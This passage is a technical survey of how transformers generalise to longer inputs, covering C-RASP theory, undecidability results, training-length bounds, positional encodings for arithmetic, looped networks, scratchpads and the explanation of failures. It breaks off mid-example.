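Huang and colleagues connect C-RASP with learning by studying an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner selects from the transformers that can read up to n symbols and are correct on every string of up to n/2 symbols. It selects one with almost the lowest possible penalty, which grows with the number of layers and attention heads, the precision of the numbers, the size of the weights and the strength of attention between distant positions.

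They prove that if the task has a C-RASP program, then for every n above some length N₀, the transformer this learner picks is correct on all strings of up to n symbols, although it was fitted only to strings of up to n/2.

The proof works by elimination. The correct program corresponds to transformers whose penalty stays below a fixed ceiling at every length, so the learner never has to pick one with a much higher penalty. Only finitely many algorithms fit under that ceiling. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once n/2 exceeds the longest of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

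Unlike this procedure, ordinary training uses only a sample of strings, may not fit them perfectly and does not minimise this penalty. Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights tend to keep attention between unfamiliar positions weak, which would have a similar effect to part of the penalty. The theorem also gives no value for N₀.

Huang and colleagues use a separate argument to show that copying and adding n-digit numbers fall outside the theorem. In the transformers that the theorem covers, the amount of information that can pass from the first half of a 2N-symbol input to the second is only proportional to log N, roughly enough to record a fixed number of counts. Ten counts of up to 1,000 take about 100 bits, whereas copying an arbitrary string of 1,000 bits requires all 1,000.

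### How well the theory predicted the experiments

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. They counted a sequence as correct only if the output was right at every step. On eight algorithmic tasks, the transformers generalised where a C-RASP program existed and failed where none was known. Transformers without position information succeeded on the tasks whose programs do not need it.

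The second test used 17 simple formal languages on which LSTMs generally do well but transformers had given mixed results that nobody could explain. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of them and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers generalised only on the 13. One of the tasks they failed was deciding whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is b, which requires a recurrent network to remember only one symbol.

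This is strong evidence for the theory within the range of the tests. However, Huang and colleagues chose training settings that worked well on lengths of up to nearly 100, so the experiments show what a transformer can do with favourable settings. The longest test inputs were only three times as long as those in training. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard tool for such questions, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes it as the most predictive account known.

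### The training length that would guarantee success

The theorem gives no value for N₀. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate how long the training strings must be to distinguish any two different C-RASP programs of a given size, even for programs of depth two. If we could calculate this length, a learner could in principle list all programs of that size, test each one on every string up to that length, and be certain that any program that passed was correct.

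The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues translate each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if and only if the equation has a solution.

Any polynomial equation can be broken into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. The number of times a letter occurs stands for the value of a variable. Addition is then easy, because a program can check that the number of x's plus the number of y's equals the number of z's. Multiplication needs a pattern. The string for 3 · 2 = 6 is

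xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY

It has three x's, two y's and six z's. The capitals are extra symbols that help the program check that every block has the same size. At each y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at each Y the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal. Further comparisons check that each variable has the same value wherever it appears.

If we could calculate a sufficient training length, we could run the program for any equation on all strings up to that length. If it rejected them all, it would be the same as a program that always rejects, and the equation would have no solution. This would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, so the calculation must be impossible.

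A short equation can require very long strings. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y > 0 has x = 1,766,319,049. The translation needs a letter for x², so the shortest string that the program accepts has more than 3 × 10¹⁸ symbols. On shorter strings, the program behaves exactly like one that always rejects.

Yang and colleagues also study transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere, including inside attention. These transformers can count only up to some limit, so they cannot tell which of two symbols is more common when both counts are large. A sufficient training length does exist for them, but it can be exponential in the size of the program. For example, a program that accepts only the string of exactly one million a's can be short, because one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, but it gives the same answer, "reject", for every shorter string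 of a's.

### What the worst case leaves open

These results describe the hardest programs of each size, so an ordinary task may be much easier. For C-RASP programs of depth one, Chen, Ma and Li showed in 2025 that the necessary length is only polynomial in the largest constant in the program. The impossibility result also concerns whether a learner can be certain it has found the right program. A learner that prefers simple programs may still find the right one from short strings, as the networks of Huang and colleagues apparently did, but a longer string could reveal a mistake.

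Yang and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why transformers eventually fail even on tasks they can represent. This is possible, but the experiments don't establish it, because imperfect training could cause the same failures. The exponential bound also depends on how we measure length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* obtains a polynomial bound by measuring strings in a compressed form called power words, which abbreviate repetitions. In this form, a string of a million a's is only slightly longer than the written number 1,000,000.

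Earlier bounds were more favourable because they covered a narrower class of networks. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, show that two one-layer transformers that nearly agree on short strings also nearly agree on long ones. The strings must reach a length of the order of the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε²

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, and L measures the size of the weights. S is the number of symbols in the alphabet, and ε is the permitted error. Position labels repeat every Δ places, and attention can depend on exact distance only within τ places. Doubling the alphabet multiplies the second term by 64, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by four.

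The proof replaces each long string with a short one that has nearly the same effect on both networks. For example, if a network responds only to the share of each symbol, the proof can replace a string of a million symbols with 30 per cent a's with a much shorter one that has the same share. Izzo and colleagues also give a bound for two layers. This bound is consistent with the impossibility result because their networks must respond smoothly to small changes, whereas the result of a C-RASP comparison can change when a single symbol does.

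### Why a few long strings can beat many short ones

All these bounds assume that the learner sees every string up to some length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) allows for a limited number of examples and finds that making them longer is often better than collecting more.

One of their tasks is to say whether a string contains every letter of an alphabet. With 15 letters, the answer is no for any string shorter than 15 symbols. At exactly 15 symbols, only about one random string in 335,000 contains every letter, so even a large training set may have no example with the answer yes. A random string needs about 50 symbols on average to include all 15 letters, so making the strings a few times longer provides examples of both answers.

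The general theory covers fixed-precision transformers without position information. Such a network behaves like a machine that can never return to a state it has left. Henry and colleagues combine the machine for the correct function with the machine for the learned function, and let C be an upper limit on the number of times the combined machine can change state. If the two functions agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings.

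With random training strings, each new symbol moves the combined machine forward with a probability of at least 1/s, where s is the number of symbols in the alphabet, unless the machine has already reached a final state. Let a be the probability of at least C successes in K attempts, each with a chance of 1/s. After training on N strings of up to K symbols, the error rate on longer random strings is, with high probability, at most

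(s/(s − 1)) · B/(N · a)

B grows with the size of the networks and the level of confidence required. For an alphabet of two symbols and C = 10, the table shows how many strings the bound requires, relative to the number needed if every string were informative. It also shows this ratio multiplied by K, which is the relative number of symbols.

| K | a | Relative number of strings | Relative number of symbols |
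|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 15.1% | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 58.8% | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 88.5% | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | 99.97% | 1.0 | 40 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings by a factor of about 600. Increasing the length beyond 25 adds little information and increases the total amount of text. Henry and colleagues also prove that for some tasks the error cannot be much lower than this formula suggests, so the trade-off is not just due to a loose bound.

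They tested the prediction on three families of tasks, with ten random seeds and test strings five times as long as the training strings. Besides the letters task, the networks had to detect a certain number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, or list the symbols that had followed the current symbol earlier in the string. Harder versions of each task needed longer training strings and more of them. As predicted, using longer strings often greatly reduced the number needed. The size of the trained network had relatively little effect.

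Henry and colleagues counted only runs that got every training answer right. The theory assumes a learner that draws random parameters until it finds a set that fits the training data, which is only a rough model of gradient descent. Its constants are too large to give a useful training length for real networks.

An earlier experiment on addition fits the same pattern. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on data sets with different maximum lengths. They used fewer examples when the numbers were longer, so every set had about the same total number of digits.

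| Digits in training | Examples | Generalised up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 120 million | 10 digits |
| 1–20 | 60 million | 25 digits |
| 1–30 | 40 million | 45 digits |
| 1–40 | 30 million | 100 digits |

The networks trained on the fewest but longest examples generalised furthest, both in absolute terms and relative to their training length. This supports the theory of Henry and colleagues but does not test it directly, because these transformers used position information, which the theory does not cover.

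### Helping the network line up digits

Before a network can apply the column rules of addition, it has to find the digits that belong in the same column. Zhou, Alon and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle, because the rules are few. When they trained networks on 10-digit sums without help matching digits, a common mistake on 11-digit sums was to use a digit next to the correct one.

The usual ways of encoding position make this worse. When each position has its own encoding, the encodings for positions beyond the training length are never trained. Encodings based on distance do not solve the problem, because the distance between matching digits also changes with length. In 478+256, the 4 and the 2 are four places apart, but matching digits in a sum of two six-digit numbers are seven places apart.

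Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Reversed digits.** The sum 478 + 256 = 734 becomes 874+652=437. The network then writes the units first, so each new digit depends only on one column and the carry from the column before.
- **Index hints.** A letter marks each column, so 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. To find the digits it needs, the network looks for the matching letter, which has a short RASP-L program.
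- **Randomised positions.** During training, a short input receives position numbers drawn at random from a large range, in increasing order. Three symbols might have positions 12, 57 and 140. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) introduced this method so that long test inputs would not contain unfamiliar positions.
- **Abacus embeddings.** The position count restarts with each number, so all units digits share one position, all tens digits share the next, and so on. In training, the count begins at a random value between 1 and 100.
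- **Position coupling.** Matching digits receive the same position number, as they do with Abacus embeddings.

In most of the 20 runs by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, transformers given index hints and reversed digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly once the training numbers had more than 40 digits. The test used sums such as 381 + 619 = 1000, in which a carry passes through every column. With the digits in the normal order, index hints were enough for random sums, which rarely have long chains of carries, but the networks generalised to the harder sums only when the training data included many long chains.

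Zhou, Alon and colleagues went further and combined reversed digits and index hints with randomised positions and an encoding called FIRE, which applies a learned function to a ratio that compares the distance between two symbols with the position of the later one. The ratio stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) introduced Abacus embeddings. They also used looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, and fed the input in again at each layer. *Position Coupling* (2024) reports the longest extrapolation of these methods.

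| Method | Digits in training | Digits in test | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE, randomised positions and index hints | Up to 40 | 100 | Over 98%, best of 10 runs |
| Abacus embeddings, standard transformer | Up to 20 | Up to 100 | 92.9%, mean of 3 runs |
| Abacus embeddings, looped transformer | Up to 20 | Up to 100 | 99.1%, mean of 3 runs |
| Position coupling | Up to 30 | Up to 200 | Nearly all |

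### Whether the gains are stable

The 98 per cent figure is from the best of ten runs, which differed widely even though all were perfect on lengths seen in training. Zhou, Alon and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the training examples separately and found that either could make a large difference. Stronger regularisation, which discourages large weights or switches off parts of the network at random during training, reduced the variation only slightly. A larger network did not help either. The network with 5 million parameters reached 80 per cent on 100-digit sums, more than the one with 268 million.

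Abacus embeddings appear to be more reliable. Their three runs averaged 99.1 per cent, so none can have scored below 97.3 per cent. Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional failure, but the contrast with the earlier results is large. *Position Coupling* also describes its results as robust. These methods are probably more reliable because they encode directly which digits match, whereas with index hints the network still has to learn to use the letters.

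None of these methods gives a network that can add numbers of any length. Zhou, Alon and colleagues used only 102 column markers, so they could not label the columns of much longer sums. With Abacus embeddings, the position count starts at 100 at most and the sum of two 20-digit numbers has up to 21 digits, so training covers positions up to 120. McLeish and colleagues report generalisation to about 120 digits and note that a wider range of starting values would extend it. The results are therefore compatible with the proof that the limit theorem does not cover ordinary n-digit addition.

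The benefits of Abacus embeddings depend on the task. McLeish and colleagues trained transformers to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits each. When the numbers had up to 30 digits, Abacus embeddings raised accuracy from 55 per cent with FIRE to 69 per cent. When the lists had up to 30 numbers instead, they lowered it from 21 to 10 per cent. Abacus embeddings line up digits, which helps a network compare longer numbers but not keep track of more of them. When both the numbers and the lists were longer, even the best combination of encodings sorted fewer than 5 per cent of the lists correctly.

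## Working in explicit steps

An ordinary transformer passes every input through the same number of layers, but most procedures for logical tasks need more steps as the input grows. Column addition takes one step per column, so adding two 100-digit numbers takes ten times as many steps as adding two 10-digit numbers. A network that had learned a single step could handle longer inputs by repeating that step more times.

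Fujisawa and Kanai proposed designing networks this way and called the idea "explicit division of processing". The network would solve part of the task, keep the partial result and continue from there, using the same few operations each time. When adding numbers, the partial result would be the digits worked out so far, and in Sudoku it would be a grid with a few more cells filled in. Recurrent networks already carry partial results in their memory, but only as lists of numbers. Fujisawa and Kanai suggested also recording these results as discrete symbols and making each step small enough for the network to assign high confidence to its result.

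They did not build such a network, but other researchers have tried versions of the idea. Some apply the same layers repeatedly, some train a network on the intermediate states of a known algorithm, and some have the network write out its steps.

### Repeating the same layers

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) introduced networks that were later called deep-thinking networks. These networks repeatedly apply one block of four layers with the same weights, and the block can run more times during testing than during training. Each run, or iteration, processes the whole input, so the number of iterations does not depend on the input's length. The layers are convolutional, so each position combines information from itself and its neighbours, using the same weights at every position.

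One task was to find the parity of every initial part of a bit string, so that 1001 becomes 1110. Recurrent networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 25 to 35 per cent of 40-bit strings when they ran for 9 to 11 iterations. Non-recurrent networks with the same number of layers did slightly worse. With more iterations, the recurrent networks solved over 90 per cent of the longer strings. In another task, recurrent networks learned to mark the shortest path through mazes of 9 × 9 cells. They solved about half of 13 × 13 mazes with 20 iterations, the number used in training, and over 70 per cent with 25.

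Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the iteration at which the network was most confident. The choice matters because too many iterations can ruin a correct answer, a problem that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call overthinking. They made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, feeds the original problem into the block at every iteration, so the network cannot lose it. The second is a training method called progressive loss:

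1. Run the block for a random number of iterations, without using them to adjust the weights.
2. Run it for a further random number of iterations, up to a total of 30.
3. Adjust the weights so that these further iterations bring the output closer to the right answer.

The network therefore has to improve on whatever partial solution it receives, rather than rely on a trick that works only at, say, the fifth iteration.

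With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97 per cent of 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations, while the original design solved none. The extra iterations were necessary because each layer moves information by one place and an iteration with recall has five layers, so the first bit needs roughly 100 iterations to affect the last of 512.

Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97 per cent of 59 × 59 mazes on average. Without progressive loss they solved 83 per cent, and without recall they failed. On 201 × 201 mazes, they solved 74 of 100 after 2,000 iterations, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel out of 166,464.

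The output of these networks settles, and further iterations leave it almost unchanged, so they do not need a rule for when to stop. Bansal and colleagues tested this by interfering with the computation. When they set all the hidden numbers to zero after 50 iterations, the network solved the maze again. When they replaced the hidden numbers with those from a different maze, it returned to the solution of the maze in its input. These tests are good evidence that the network had learned a repeatable procedure, because they show that it can recover from a bad intermediate state, which high accuracy alone would not show.

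### When more repetition does not help

Networks that solve mazes of one size may still fail on larger ones. Bansal and colleagues also trained networks with a loss that gave later iterations more weight, and these solved 93.8 per cent of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 mazes.

The random seed can matter just as much. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) trained networks with recall on 9 × 9 mazes, and the networks solved 99.9 per cent of 13 × 13 mazes. On 31 × 31 mazes they averaged 74 per cent, but one run solved nearly all and another only 48 per cent. Progressive loss raised the average only to 75 per cent, well below what Bansal and colleagues had reported on much larger mazes. The two studies may have used different training settings, but the gap suggests the earlier result is not easy to reproduce.

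Tran and colleagues' method, DART, adds a second network, called a critic, which learns to distinguish the first network's answers from slightly blurred correct ones. The first network then trains both to match the right answer and to get a high score from the critic. This raised accuracy on 31 × 31 mazes to 99.9 per cent. Label smoothing, a much simpler change that trains the network to give each right output a probability slightly below 1, reached 98.2 per cent, so most of the gain on mazes did not require a critic.

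On chess puzzles, where the network has to find the best move, label smoothing did not help. Accuracy with standard training peaked at 81 per cent around the 30th iteration and fell to 1 per cent by the 50th. DART raised the peak to 85 per cent, but accuracy still fell to 11 per cent. Progressive loss kept accuracy at 83 per cent, so both studies found that progressive loss helps against overthinking on chess.

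Two small networks from 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, also repeat their layers and do well on hard puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has a slow part and a fast part. The Tiny Recursive Model replaces both with one small block, usually of two layers. It keeps two lists of numbers, a workspace and a draft answer. In each cycle, it updates the workspace several times and then revises the draft once.

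Tran and colleagues trained the Tiny Recursive Model on Sudoku grids with 20 per cent of the cells hidden. With three cycles of six workspace updates, it solved 95.5 per cent of grids with 30 per cent hidden, 78.1 per cent with 40 per cent hidden and 32.3 per cent with half hidden. Doubling the number of cycles raised the result for half-hidden grids only to 32.6 per cent. Some of the drop may not reflect wrong reasoning, because a grid with many hidden cells may have more than one solution, and a valid answer can then differ from the stored one.

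The contrast with mazes probably comes from the tasks themselves. In a maze without loops, a cell with only one open neighbour is a dead end and cannot be on the path, unless it is the start or the end. Repeatedly filling in the dead ends leaves only the path, so a simple local rule is enough if it runs for long enough. A hard Sudoku may require a guess that the solver later has to withdraw. Tran and colleagues note that current recurrent models have no explicit mechanism for checking a guess and going back.

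### Looped transformers

The same approach works for transformers. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, start from the observation that addition and parity have no known RASP-L program. They show that each task does have a short one if a loop can run it about once per digit. For binary addition, each pass works on all the columns at once. It replaces the two numbers with their column sums, ignoring carries, and with the carries moved one column to the left. The sum 3 + 1 then becomes:

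011 + 001
010 + 010
000 + 100
100 + 000

The total is 4 in every row, and two numbers of n bits need at most n + 1 passes before no carries remain.

The training data contained each question, its answer and the number of passes, but no intermediate results. Fan and colleagues compared the output with the right answer only after the given number of passes. The network therefore had to learn to answer a four-bit string after four passes and a five-bit string after five, using the same weights. This favours weights that make one step of progress in every pass.

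After training on up to about 20 bits, the looped transformer computed the parity of more than 40 bits almost perfectly. It also added and copied almost perfectly at lengths where ordinary transformers failed. A transformer that always ran its block 20 times improved on some tasks but did less well than the looped transformer, which suggests that matching the number of passes to the input length was important.

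At test time, Fan and colleagues either supplied the number of passes or chose the pass with the highest confidence. The confidence rule worked well when they averaged confidence over many inputs of the same length. For single inputs, it remained reliable on tasks where the output stopped changing with further passes, such as addition, but was less reliable on others, such as parity. This limits the rule in practice, because a user often has only one input.

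| Network | Training | Test | Correct | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking network | 32 bits | 40–44 bits | Over 90% | At the most confident iteration |
| Deep-thinking network | 9 × 9 mazes | 13 × 13 mazes | Over 70% | At the most confident iteration |
| With recall and progressive loss | 32 bits | 512 bits | 97% | Any time after the output settles |
| With recall and progressive loss | 9 × 9 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes | 97% | Any time after the output settles |
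| Looped transformer | Parity, up to about 20 bits | Over 40 bits | Nearly all | After a given number of passes, or at the most confident pass |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Sudoku, 20% hidden | Sudoku, 50% hidden | 32% | After a set number of cycles |

### Training on an algorithm's intermediate states

None of these networks were trained on the intermediate steps of a correct solution, which the CLRS benchmark supplies as hints. A hint records the state of an algorithm's variables, such as the pair of numbers that a sorting algorithm is comparing. Networks usually learn to predict each hint along with the final answer, but Mahdavi and colleagues got better results without hints.

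Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, argue that hints are useful but that networks need a different way of learning from them. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, relies on the fact that an algorithm can take the same next step on many different inputs. Bubble sort, for example, compares neighbouring numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. It begins by swapping 2 and 1 on both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3], but on [2, 5, 1, 3] it first compares 2 and 5 and leaves them in place.

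Bevilacqua and colleagues express this as a causal model. The state of the algorithm has a part S that determines the next step and a part C that has no effect on it. In bubble sort, S is the pair under comparison and C is the rest of the list. Changing C from one value, c, to another, c′, then leaves the probabilities for the next step unchanged:

P(next step | S, C set to c) = P(next step | S, C set to c′)

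A network should have the same property, but it receives the whole state, with nothing to mark which part matters. Hint-ReLIC therefore gives it pairs of inputs, an original and an enlarged version with the same next step. For bubble sort, the enlarged version can have more numbers at the end of the list.

The network learns to represent the right hint similarly in both versions, and differently from the wrong alternatives. Suppose a search has reached node 4 from node 2. Adding a node 7 with an edge to node 4 should not change the representation of "2 leads to 4", which should also differ from the representation of "7 leads to 4".

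Bevilacqua and colleagues prove that if changes to C do not affect how the network tells individual hints apart, they do not affect its prediction of the next step either. Each possible next step corresponds to a group of hints, so if the probability of every hint stays the same, the total for each group does too. The proof does not show that training achieves this independence from C, and in practice some of the enlarged inputs only approximately preserved the next step.

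The table shows F1 scores in per cent on inputs larger than those in training.

| Algorithm | Usual hints | No hints | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 68.5 | 95.2 |
| Quicksort | 70.5 | 71.6 | 93.3 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 57.6 | 76.8 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 46.5 | 40.8 | 72.2 |
| Breadth-first search | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Binary search | 74.6 | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| Mean of all 17 algorithms | 78.9 | 83.2 | 93.0 |

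The score on heapsort almost tripled compared with the usual hints. Part of this gain came from a simpler change: Bevilacqua and colleagues added a reverse pointer for every pointer in the hints, which by itself raised the score from 32.1 to 49.1 per cent. The enlarged inputs had at most one node more than the largest training input, so the network did not improve by practising on inputs of the test size. However, the 17 algorithms included most of those on which earlier networks had done badly, so the average gain on the full benchmark of 30 would probably be smaller.

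### Writing the steps down

A scratchpad puts intermediate results into the text a network produces. Nye and colleagues introduced the method, in which the training examples include the working as well as the answer. For 478 + 256, the working might record "4, carry 1", then "3, carry 1", then "7". Producing a longer text gives the network more computation and memory. Written symbols also remove small inaccuracies, because a hidden number that has drifted from 4 to 4.1 can still be written as 4.

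Written steps can make a task learnable. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* describes a "globality barrier", which makes a task hard for transformers to learn when the answer depends on many input symbols jointly and a few of them reveal almost nothing about it. Parity is an extreme case, because knowing 29 of 30 random bits reveals nothing about the answer. Intermediate results can divide such a task into small steps. The paper also proposes an "inductive scratchpad", in which each new state depends on the previous state rather than on all the earlier working, so later steps look much like earlier ones.

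However, a scratchpad does not guarantee length generalisation. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* cites many experiments, including work by Anil and colleagues, in which accuracy fell sharply as the working grew longer. It also offers a theoretical explanation. A transformer with suitable weights and enough room to write can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so in principle it can perform any computation, but training on short examples may never produce those weights.

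The explanation uses the idealised learner of Huang and colleagues, which generalises to longer inputs on tasks with a C-RASP program. *Barriers* proves that if the written steps use a fixed, finite alphabet and have a C-RASP program, the task belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates, where a gate can check whether enough of its inputs are 1. Transformers that write no steps are also limited to problems in TC⁰. For problems outside TC⁰, the theory therefore does not guarantee length generalisation, and it predicts failure if the test length grows fast enough relative to the training length. It does not rule out success at, for example, twice the training length.

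Working through a long computation requires the network to find the right place in its notes, which is hard if the same few symbols occur everywhere. It also has to find the latest value of something that has changed several times. *Barriers* solves the first problem with signposts, unique symbols that label each place. Longer inputs need more signposts, so the alphabet has no upper limit. For the second problem, the network writes down only changes, each with the old and the new value. Suppose place 7 starts at 0 and the notes contain these records:

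7: 0 → 1
7: 1 → 0
7: 0 → 1

The value has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now be 1. The network can determine this by counting the changes, without identifying which record came last.

With an unlimited supply of signposts, any computation a Turing machine can carry out can be written as working of this kind, and the idealised learner generalises on it. The length of the working grows only in proportion to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. A real transformer can handle only a limited length of text, so a finite supply of signposts is enough. Starting each training example at a random signpost can expose the model to all of them.

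The experiments used transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested on up to 60. For parity, the helpful format alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has one more word than the input has ones. For the input 1101, the network writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. The network only has to compare two counts, whereas writing a running result for each bit requires it to find the next bit. This format generalised to twice the training length, while a standard one failed to.

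Another task was tracking five objects through a series of shuffles, a problem that researchers believe lies outside TC⁰. With signposts, models succeeded on inputs up to 1.7 times the training length, and they did better still when they also recorded changes. Signposts also helped with evaluating logical formulas. These figures come from the best three of seven seeds, chosen on validation data that included longer inputs, so a typical run would probably do worse. The tests also went only up to twice the training length, far short of what the theorem guarantees for the idealised learner.

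### How errors accumulate

Dividing a task into steps makes each step easier, but it also creates more opportunities for error. If every step is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the probability that all n steps are right is pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, that gives

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the network completes only 37 per cent of 100-step computations without an error. At 99.9 per cent per step, the success rate is 90 per cent after 100 steps but again 37 per cent after 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to a task with many separate outputs. If a network gets each of 64 outputs right with a probability of 95 per cent, it gets all of them right only about 4 per cent of the time.

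The success rate is higher than the assumption of independence implies if errors are concentrated in a few difficult inputs, because most computations then contain no errors. It is lower if the steps become less familiar as the text grows, because later errors are then more likely. An error also does not always make the final answer wrong. In a running parity, a second error cancels the first, so with a 1 per cent chance of an error at each of 100 steps, the final answer is right about 57 per cent of the time.

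Checking can greatly reduce errors. Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the network repeats any step that fails. Only about one accepted step in 1,000 is then wrong, and the success rate after 100 steps rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, because a network that would make the same mistake again gains nothing from repeating the step.

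Correction can stop the decline. Suppose each iteration spoils a right answer with a probability of 1 per cent and repairs a wrong one with a probability of 50 per cent. In the long run, the answer is right 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or about 98 per cent, of the time, and further iterations do not lower that figure. The networks with recall behaved somewhat like this when Bansal and colleagues disturbed them. Without such repairs, repetition is harmful. In a sample of 512 chess puzzles, the standard network of Tran and colleagues found the right move at some point in 85 per cent of cases, but by the end it had lost the move in every one of those cases. A scratchpad normally keeps every error in the text, so the network has to learn to write a correction and then use it in place of the original step.

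### Whether the steps teach the algorithm

Fujisawa and Kanai warn that when developers build their own knowledge into a system, they have partly solved the task themselves. Methods that use explicit steps differ in how much of the solution developers supply. Deep-thinking networks receive only questions and answers, although their convolutional layers apply the same local rule everywhere. Looped transformers also receive the number of steps. Hint-ReLIC receives the intermediate states and requires someone who understands the algorithm well enough to enlarge an input without changing the next step. With a scratchpad, developers supply the whole procedure, worked out on examples.

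Even then, the network has to learn the rule behind each step, and the CLRS results show that it may not. Bevilacqua and colleagues note that the usual hints make networks follow the algorithm's steps more closely but have less effect on the final answers. A network can therefore learn to output the right steps without using them to reach its answer, so those steps may not explain the answer.

When the method works, the training examples already divide the task into steps, and the network learns only how to carry out a single step. For addition, this means learning the table of column rules, which helps explain why 225 worked sums were enough for Papazov and colleagues. Their network had much less to learn than a deep-thinking network that learned to solve mazes from finished solutions. Steps can also be supervised only when someone already knows a procedure for the task. Nobody can write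 out a short, reliable procedure for finding the best move in chess, so the deep-thinking networks had to learn that task from the answers alone.

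## What an explanation of a failure must provide

Written steps are one of several kinds of explanation, and each leaves some questions unanswered. For example, suppose a transformer trained on numbers between 500 and 1500 receives 1847 + 355 and outputs 2102 instead of 2202.

### Five kinds of explanation

The error pattern suggests that this mistake is a carrying error, because the answer is exactly 100 too small. It does not show whether the network failed to compute the carry or computed it and then failed to use it.

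An attribution gives each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the answer. It might show that the wrong digit, the 1 in the hundreds column, depended heavily on the 8 and the 3 above it and hardly at all on the digits to their right. We would then know which digits the network barely used in this sum, but not what it did with the others.

A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. Researchers might find an attention head that normally brings information about the tens column to the position where the network writes the hundreds digit. If the head attended to the wrong position in this sum, they have located the fault but still need to find its cause.

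An equivalent program is a short procedure that gives the same answers as the network, including the wrong ones. One candidate is ordinary column addition, except that a column passes on a carry only if its own two digits add up to at least 10. The tens digits here are 4 and 5. The carry from the units brings their total to 10, but the program carries nothing to the hundreds because the two digits alone add up to 9.

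The last kind is the model's own written working, such as "4 + 5 + 1 = 10, write 0, no carry". If the model computed its answer from this line, the line is the exact point of failure; otherwise, it is another output that needs explaining.

### Predicting and preventing failures

A good explanation of a failure on unfamiliar inputs should let us predict which other inputs will fail and what change would prevent the failure. The faulty carry rule lets us do this, but the network may instead be following a different rule, dropping every carry into the hundreds when one of the numbers is below 500, a condition that never occurred in training. Both rules produce 2102, but two further sums distinguish them.

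| Sum | Right answer | If a carry stops at a column of 9 | If small numbers block the carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 + 355 | 2202 | 2102 | 2102 |
| 1847 + 365 | 2212 | 2212 | 2112 |
| 1847 + 655 | 2502 | 2402 | 2502 |

The rules also suggest different remedies. If carries stop at a column of 9, the network needs more training sums in which one carry causes another. If small numbers are the problem, it needs training sums with small numbers.

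Faithfulness is a separate requirement. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). Stated working can be unfaithful by including something that played no part in the answer or omitting something that did. An unfaithful explanation may still predict well for a while. For example, "It fails on long chains of carries" could be reliable even if nobody knows why. But a prediction not based on the network's actual computation is more likely to be wrong on new kinds of input.

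### Why failures resist explanation

There is an argument that failures outside the training data are especially hard to explain:

1. Fitting the training data does not commit a network to one rule.
2. Checks on inputs like the training data cannot distinguish explanations that differ only on other inputs.
3. Even for one fixed network, several explanations may pass the same checks.
4. Researchers therefore have to test an explanation of a failure on inputs where the network fails.

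The two rules for the wrong sum illustrate the danger. A network in which small numbers block the carry would add perfectly between 500 and 1500, so someone who tested it only in that range would conclude that it had learned to carry.

### Two computations behind the same working

The first premise applies to written steps as well as answers. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers to evaluate expressions modulo 97 with one intermediate step, as in

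2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

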